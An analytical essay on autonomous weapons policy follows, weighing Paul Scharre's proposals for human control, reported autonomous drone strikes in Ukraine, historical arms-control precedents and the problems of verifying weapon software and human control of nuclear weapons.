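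In an early 2020s interview with Harvard International Review, *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre gave two compelling reasons to take people out of the loop entirely. One is speed, since a defence that waits for someone to press a button will act too late to stop a rocket-propelled grenade flying towards a vehicle. The other is lost communications, for instance when an enemy jams the link to an uncrewed aircraft and nobody can check its targets.

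Scharre's standard can accommodate some of these cases. People can supervise vehicle defences, which attack incoming munitions. If an aircraft may lose its link, a person has to make the judgment before launch, which may be possible for attacks on radars in a desert. An army losing a war would find it hard to accept his antipersonnel ban, which would stop the same aircraft from hunting soldiers even if jamming left no other way to attack them.

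Scharre worries that the pressure for speed will spread beyond defences. He quoted Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre compared the danger to high-frequency trading, where algorithms have caused sudden "flash crashes" in stock markets. In a "flash war", the two sides' weapons would react to each other so quickly that people would struggle to control the escalation. Financial markets have circuit breakers that halt trading, but war has no equivalent. He said he did not know how states could limit the speed of warfare in practice.

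He also thinks people handle ambiguous orders better than AI systems do. In a standoff like the Cuban Missile Crisis, leaders can tell troops to defend themselves but not to start a war, and trust them to work out what that means. Scharre is unsure that an AI system would understand the consequences the same way.

His standard of human control only partly addresses this problem. Even if commanders on both sides had enough information to launch lawful attacks, their weapons could still provoke each other. Limits on area and time would reduce the number of such encounters but would not determine how the weapons respond to each other.

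Scharre's account also gives some reasons to doubt a sudden flash war. He said history has no real examples of accidental wars, although leaders have often miscalculated. Missiles and aircraft take time to travel, so he expected an exchange of missiles to last hours and a ground invasion to take days at least. He thought a conflict could unfold in minutes only in cyberspace. But a few hours may still not be enough for a government to find out whether the other side intended an attack.

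### Reported autonomous killings in Ukraine

In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported on a test in Ukraine two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said that quadcopters had flown to the front and switched to a "Terminator" mode. Castellanos-Jankiewicz said there were ten drones and placed the test near Bakhmut. The drones had no video feed or other link to a person. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that "everything it sees will be killed" and that his company had not repeated the trial.

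The evidence for the killings is weak. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers because piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple" of them dead. The account comes from the head of a drone manufacturer, and there was no video of the attack. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the report as unconfirmed.

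If the test happened as Kokhanovskyy described it, it would have failed Scharre's standard. The drones were limited to an area, but had no real limit on their targets. They would have attacked a surrendering soldier or a civilian who had stayed behind.

The evidence is better for a Russian drone strike in the Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026, which killed three civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, citing *The New York Times*, wrote that operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Forensic analysis showed that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

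This is good evidence that nobody was flying the drone, but weaker evidence that it chose its own target. If the operators had picked that gas station, the drone was more like a guided missile that missed. Either way, it was aimed at fuel tanks, so a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons would probably not have covered it. Scharre's broader standard would have been more relevant because it requires the person authorising an attack to know about the surroundings, including any civilians near the target.

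### Degrees of autonomy and the Anthropic dispute

Cases like this one are hard to classify with a yes or no. In October 2026, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, argued that people should stop trying to classify them that way. *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes autonomy as a spectrum that depends on both the technology and how people use it. Horowitz and Kahn wanted policymakers to ask how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets.

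That suits Scharre's limits on area, time and targets, all of which can be tighter or looser. It fits his antipersonnel ban less well, because the ban needs a threshold. Suppose an operator picks out a soldier on a video feed, the enemy jams the link, and the drone finishes the attack alone. The Pentagon's directive would probably treat the drone as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. But if the soldier surrendered in the last few seconds, the drone might not detect it, one of the dangers the ban is meant to prevent.

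Horowitz and Kahn thought that confusion over definitions had also contributed to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic objected to any use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The relationship collapsed shortly before the war in Iran began in 2026, and the Pentagon ended its contract with the company. The US military had reportedly used Claude in strikes in Iran and Venezuela. Scharre discussed the dispute that March in WHYY's *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

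Horowitz and Kahn thought part of the definitional problem was that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon used different terms for different things. They also distinguished weapons from the software that helps commanders find and recommend targets. A weapon needs narrow software that can run on board, and they thought it was not yet clear what large language models would add. With targeting software, people still decide whether to proceed.

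Horowitz's earlier work with Scharre shows why that last step matters. An officer who approves a list of targets without understanding why the software chose them is much like the person who presses a button when a light comes on. The software is not an autonomous weapon, but the officer may still lack meaningful control over the attack.

### Scharre's forecasts

In 2014 Scharre wrote for Just Security that autonomous weapons did not generally exist, though the Harpy was a notable exception. In his October 2018 slides, he wrote that the basic technology for weapons that hunt and attack on their own was "here". In the Harvard interview a few years later, he said he could see no programmes in the United States or China to build fully autonomous weapons, though he added that secret ones might exist.

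Scharre gave his most detailed forecasts in an interview with 80,000 Hours that appears to date from late 2025. He expected isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years, but not large numbers of them. He thought small swarms and wider use might come in 15 to 20 years, and something close to war at machine speed in 30 or 40.

If the drone counts as autonomous, the Zaporizhzhia strike fits the first of these forecasts, although it came within about a year. The test near Bakhmut, if Kokhanovskyy's account is right, had already happened when Scharre spoke. Neither case shows that armies have begun to use such weapons on a large scale, and neither is much evidence of what will happen in 2045.

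Software that helps find targets was already spreading when Scharre spoke. He said militaries were automating parts of that work step by step, and that the time needed to pass a target to artillery might fall from hours to minutes in the next five to ten years. Over 15 to 20 years, he expected AI to analyse more of the intelligence that reaches commanders and to suggest more of their courses of action. In October 2026, Horowitz and Kahn described systems that recommend targets to commanders. These systems are consistent with the trend he described but do not show whether his dates are right. He told 80,000 Hours that the pace of AI kept surprising him, and that some things he had once expected by 2040 were already happening.

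## What earlier arms control suggests, and which limits could be checked

A standard of human control does little good if armies drop it as soon as a war goes badly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Megan Lamberth, his colleague at CNAS, studied which limits last by comparing attempts to restrain weapons from antiquity to the present.

### Desirability and feasibility

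In their account, whether a limit succeeds depends on its desirability and its feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and the risk of destabilizing a crisis or a political order. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons, but they are far more useful, and the nuclear powers have kept them.

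Feasibility depends on four things:

- how clear the limit is;
- whether states are able to comply with it, especially in war;
- whether they can verify that others comply;
- how many states have to take part.

The study's summary table has 44 entries, from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Three regulate how militaries use a weapon. Of these, the rules on submarines and the 1980 rules on land mines failed, and the 1980 rules on incendiary weapons had mixed results. Another 16 ban the use of a weapon. Nine of those bans held at least for the most part, four failed or were short-lived, and the outcome of three is unknown. The table lists all four treaties that also ban developing, producing and stockpiling a weapon as generally successful, with some exceptions.

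The case histories are better evidence than the table's totals. Scharre and Lamberth chose and coded the cases themselves, the table comes from Scharre's doctoral thesis on autonomous weapons, and some of the coding is debatable. They rate the incendiary rules a "mixed success" in the table but call the 1980 rules on mines and incendiaries "a miserable failure" in the text. They also count a 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities as a ban, although it let air forces bomb defended ones. Chemical weapons appear in four entries, so the cases are not independent.

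### What held in wartime

In 1899 European governments banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas. Germany argued that the ban did not apply because canisters were not projectiles. Soon both sides were firing gas shells. But in the Second World War, all the major powers had chemical weapons and hardly used them in battle.

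The economist Thomas Schelling thought the simplicity of "no gas" helped, because "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Scharre and Lamberth agreed, but they did not think the 1925 treaty banning gas was decisive. By 1939 armies knew that gas would not win battles and that the enemy would retaliate with it. The case therefore supports simple bans only for weapons that armies can do without.

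Limits on bombing cities were less clear. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, and Poland could do little to retaliate. For nearly a year, Britain and Germany officially confined their attacks on each other to military targets, many of them in or near cities. On 24 August 1940 several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler launched the Blitz, and neither side held back after that.

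The law required submarine crews to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to provide for the safety of the people on board. Crews could hardly comply, because a surfaced submarine was easy to ram or shoot and had no room for passengers. Germany followed the rules at the start of both world wars but abandoned them each time, partly because Britain armed its merchant ships. The United States protested against German sinkings in 1915, but it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Scharre recalled that order on a Carnegie Council podcast and warned that armies could drop their early restrictions on AI in the same way.

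The ban on blinding lasers, which has held since 1995, covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It defines these weapons by purpose rather than power, so changes in laser technology have not made it obsolete. Many armies could build such weapons, but none has fielded them. Armies also give up little by complying, since they may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whose work the study builds on, has called the ban a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons.

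Scharre and Lamberth concluded that complete bans hold better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A breach of a complete ban is easier to recognise, and leaders can keep a banned weapon locked away, whereas rules on use depend on the judgment of pilots and captains. The main exceptions are the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which had complicated rules but needed only two parties and applied in peacetime. Even these have not lasted, and the most recent, New START, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

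Whether an agreement was legally binding seemed to make little or no difference. Governments broke binding treaties on gas and bombing, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons though no agreement required it. This finding suits Scharre, who does not insist that his standard of human involvement be legally binding. But the evidence is thin. All six informal or non-binding arrangements in the table had at least some success, perhaps because informal understandings that fail tend to leave little record. The table also omits two public appeals that failed, Roosevelt's and a 1938 League of Nations resolution against bombing civilians.

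Fear of reprisal mattered much more. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the 2023 journal version of the study, cites James Morrow's research on 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too, and that "unilateral restraint is rare". This check disappears when the victims cannot retaliate, as when Bashar al-Assad used gas against his own people in Syria. A government would likewise have least to fear from using autonomous drones against people who have no comparable weapons.

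### Land mines and the missing powers

The 1980 rules on land mines required armies to keep mines away from civilians, for instance by marking minefields. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, and they had killed thousands of civilians. When the CCW held its first conference on mines in 1995, only 14 states supported a ban. Governments and campaigners who wanted a ban took the matter outside the CCW, and in 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty.

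Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons start with many more governments behind them, since about 100 backed binding rules at the CCW's conference in November 2026. But Scharre and Lamberth suggested that many countries that gave up mines after the Cold War may have felt they were not using them anyway. Few armies that have watched the war in Ukraine would feel that way about drones.

In 2024 Scharre wrote that a ban on autonomous weapons would be meaningless without the major military powers. His own study gives reasons to doubt this. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but by 2022 it had 164 members, and states had destroyed more than 53 million mines or removed them from their arsenals. In 2014 the United States pledged not to use antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over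 a wide area, had 123 members, and none of them had used the weapons. The United States also changed its policy on cluster munitions without joining that treaty. The study called the power of such bans to stigmatise a weapon "undeniable".

Russia has shown no such restraint. In 2022 it used at least seven types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch, as well as cluster munitions. The United States later relaxed its restraint by supplying Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia.

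It is therefore too strong to call a treaty without the major powers meaningless. Such a treaty can restrain its members and put pressure on governments that care about criticism. Many countries could also acquire autonomous drones, so a treaty with 100 members would bind many possible users, unlike a similar treaty on nuclear weapons. But it cannot reassure the neighbours of a hostile power that stays out.

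### Scharre's five measures against his own criteria

This history is a problem for Scharre's main proposal, a standard of human involvement, because that standard restricts how weapons are used, as the rules on submarines and bombing did. An army under pressure could accept slightly less information, a larger area or a longer mission each month without ever clearly breaking the standard. Campaigners can cite the same cases as evidence for a simple ban.

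But a total ban, though clear, would be undesirable because it would take away weapons that armies value, including missile defences. The mixed treaty that Human Rights Watch wants would avoid this problem, but its regulations would also be rules about use.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could also make exceptions through its definitions, as the cluster munitions treaty does. Members of that treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use cluster munitions, but the definition excludes some similar weapons. Australia used the definition to keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions. A new treaty could likewise ban "autonomous weapons" in its first article and define the term to exclude missile defences.

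Scharre and Lamberth's study predates the five measures Scharre proposed in 2024, so it does not rate them. The ratings below apply the study's criteria to those measures and are Scharre's own only where he is named.

The standard of human involvement is desirable because commanders generally want to know what their weapons will hit. But it is unclear unless states add exact limits on area and time, and it is hard to verify because what a commander knew leaves no physical trace. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that rules have to be achievable and that "no autonomy" probably is not, which is the best argument for accepting a less clear-cut rule.

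A ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons would be much clearer. The Mine Ban Treaty distinguishes mines that people set off from mines that vehicles set off, so this legal line has worked before. Scharre considers such a ban desirable, but armies that face jamming may not, and many states would have to join. Compliance would also be less secure than with mines, because a software update could turn a drone that targets vehicles into one that targets people.

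Countries could easily agree to share good practice in testing, but doing so would restrain them very little. As a precedent for such sharing, Scharre told the Carnegie Council that during the Cold War the United States gave its rivals a technology that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because it did not want a rogue Soviet officer to be able to use one.

Only a few states would need to agree to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and most of them have good reason to do so. But this commitment is the hardest of the five limits to verify.

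Rules of the road for autonomous drones and ships fit the criteria best. Other navies can see how a vessel behaves near their ships, the rules would apply in peacetime, and a few major powers could start without everyone else. Lamberth and Scharre called such an agreement "low hanging fruit". It would reduce the risk of an unintended clash, but it would not protect anyone once a war had begun.

### Checking what a weapon's software does

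Two drones with the same body, camera and warhead may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator to pick a target or picks one itself. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to examine the code, which might also reveal how to defeat the weapon. Governments have always worried that inspections would expose their secrets, but they have often found ways to inspect physical weapons without doing so. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, only one of which was banned. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, but there is no equivalent measurement for AI.

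One of the four approaches Scharre and Lamberth considered was intrusive inspections, in which outside observers would examine the software itself. But a state could install different software as soon as the observers left, far faster than it could build a new missile. In their 2023 article, Scharre and Lamberth discussed devices that would report any change to a weapon's code, and chips with the permitted code built in. They also thought constant monitoring could be dangerous, because a routine update on the eve of a conflict could look like cheating. They thought inspections would remain a weak option until someone solved the problem of updates.

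States could instead restrict physical features that are easy to see and hard to change. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional, because a ban on only the nuclear ones would have been harder to check. By the same logic, states worried about swarms of small antipersonnel drones could ban every small armed drone. This version of the ban would be the easiest to verify, but it is also one of the least likely to win support because it would outlaw the piloted drones that both armies in Ukraine depend on.

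States can check rules on observable behaviour, such as how close an autonomous ship may come to another vessel, without reading any code. This approach suits Scharre's rules of the road, but not decisions that rivals cannot observe. A state could also change a ship's behaviour with a software update, although other navies would see the result.

The fourth approach is to control computing hardware. Training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, and a few countries control the equipment for making them. In October 2022 the United States used that position to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Controlling chips does little about drones, because running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, and trained models can leak or spread as open-source software. Target-seeking drones also need image recognition, among other skills, and the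 computing power needed to reach a given standard of it halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2021. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that controls on chips would leave 99 per cent of AI applications untouched.

Many agreements have worked without formal inspections, including the 1925 ban on gas, because states could see what others were doing. War would also provide some evidence about autonomous weapons, such as the forensic analysis after the Russian strike in the Zaporizhzhia region. If investigators kept finding that drones with no link to an operator had struck people, they could build a case that an army was breaking a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons. They would learn much less about whether its commanders had met a standard requiring sufficient information.

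### Human control of nuclear weapons

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that human control over the use of nuclear weapons "seems like a really low bar to clear". To explain why such control matters, he described a night in September 1983 when a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew the system was new and doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. Ground radars detected nothing, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Scharre doubts that an AI system would make such a judgment reliably, partly because there is no data from a real surprise nuclear attack to train it on.

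Scharre would allow some uses of AI in nuclear operations. He said it could track mobile missile launchers or look for reasons why an alarm might be false. Such uses complicate the commitment, because a leader who decides within minutes based on an AI system's analysis is still formally in control. He wants the nuclear powers to spell out what the commitment allows.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. According to Scharre, this left Russia as the only permanent member of the Security Council without such a commitment. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, called the agreement "a valuable first step" but described overall progress as modest.

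Scharre has no solution for verification. He told 80,000 Hours that countries can count missile silos and that a submarine has to come into port eventually, but whether a country keeps a promise about human control depends on its software and procedures. No nuclear power would let a rival examine those closely.

However, he thinks some limits are worth keeping whatever rivals do. If the United States believes that automating a nuclear launch would be unwise, it has no reason to copy a country that does it. He compared this to biological weapons, which the United States has given up even though others may have secret programmes, because the weapons could harm the country that used them. But one country's restraint does little to guarantee another's. The Soviet Union was building a large secret biological weapons programme even as it joined the treaty that banned such weapons. Scharre's argument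 also does not extend to most autonomous weapons, which an army may want because its enemy has them.

After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this. As Bessent described it, the agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons. It is stricter than the Pentagon's own directive if it means that a person must approve every attack, but it may require no change if a commander's decision to switch a weapon on is enough.
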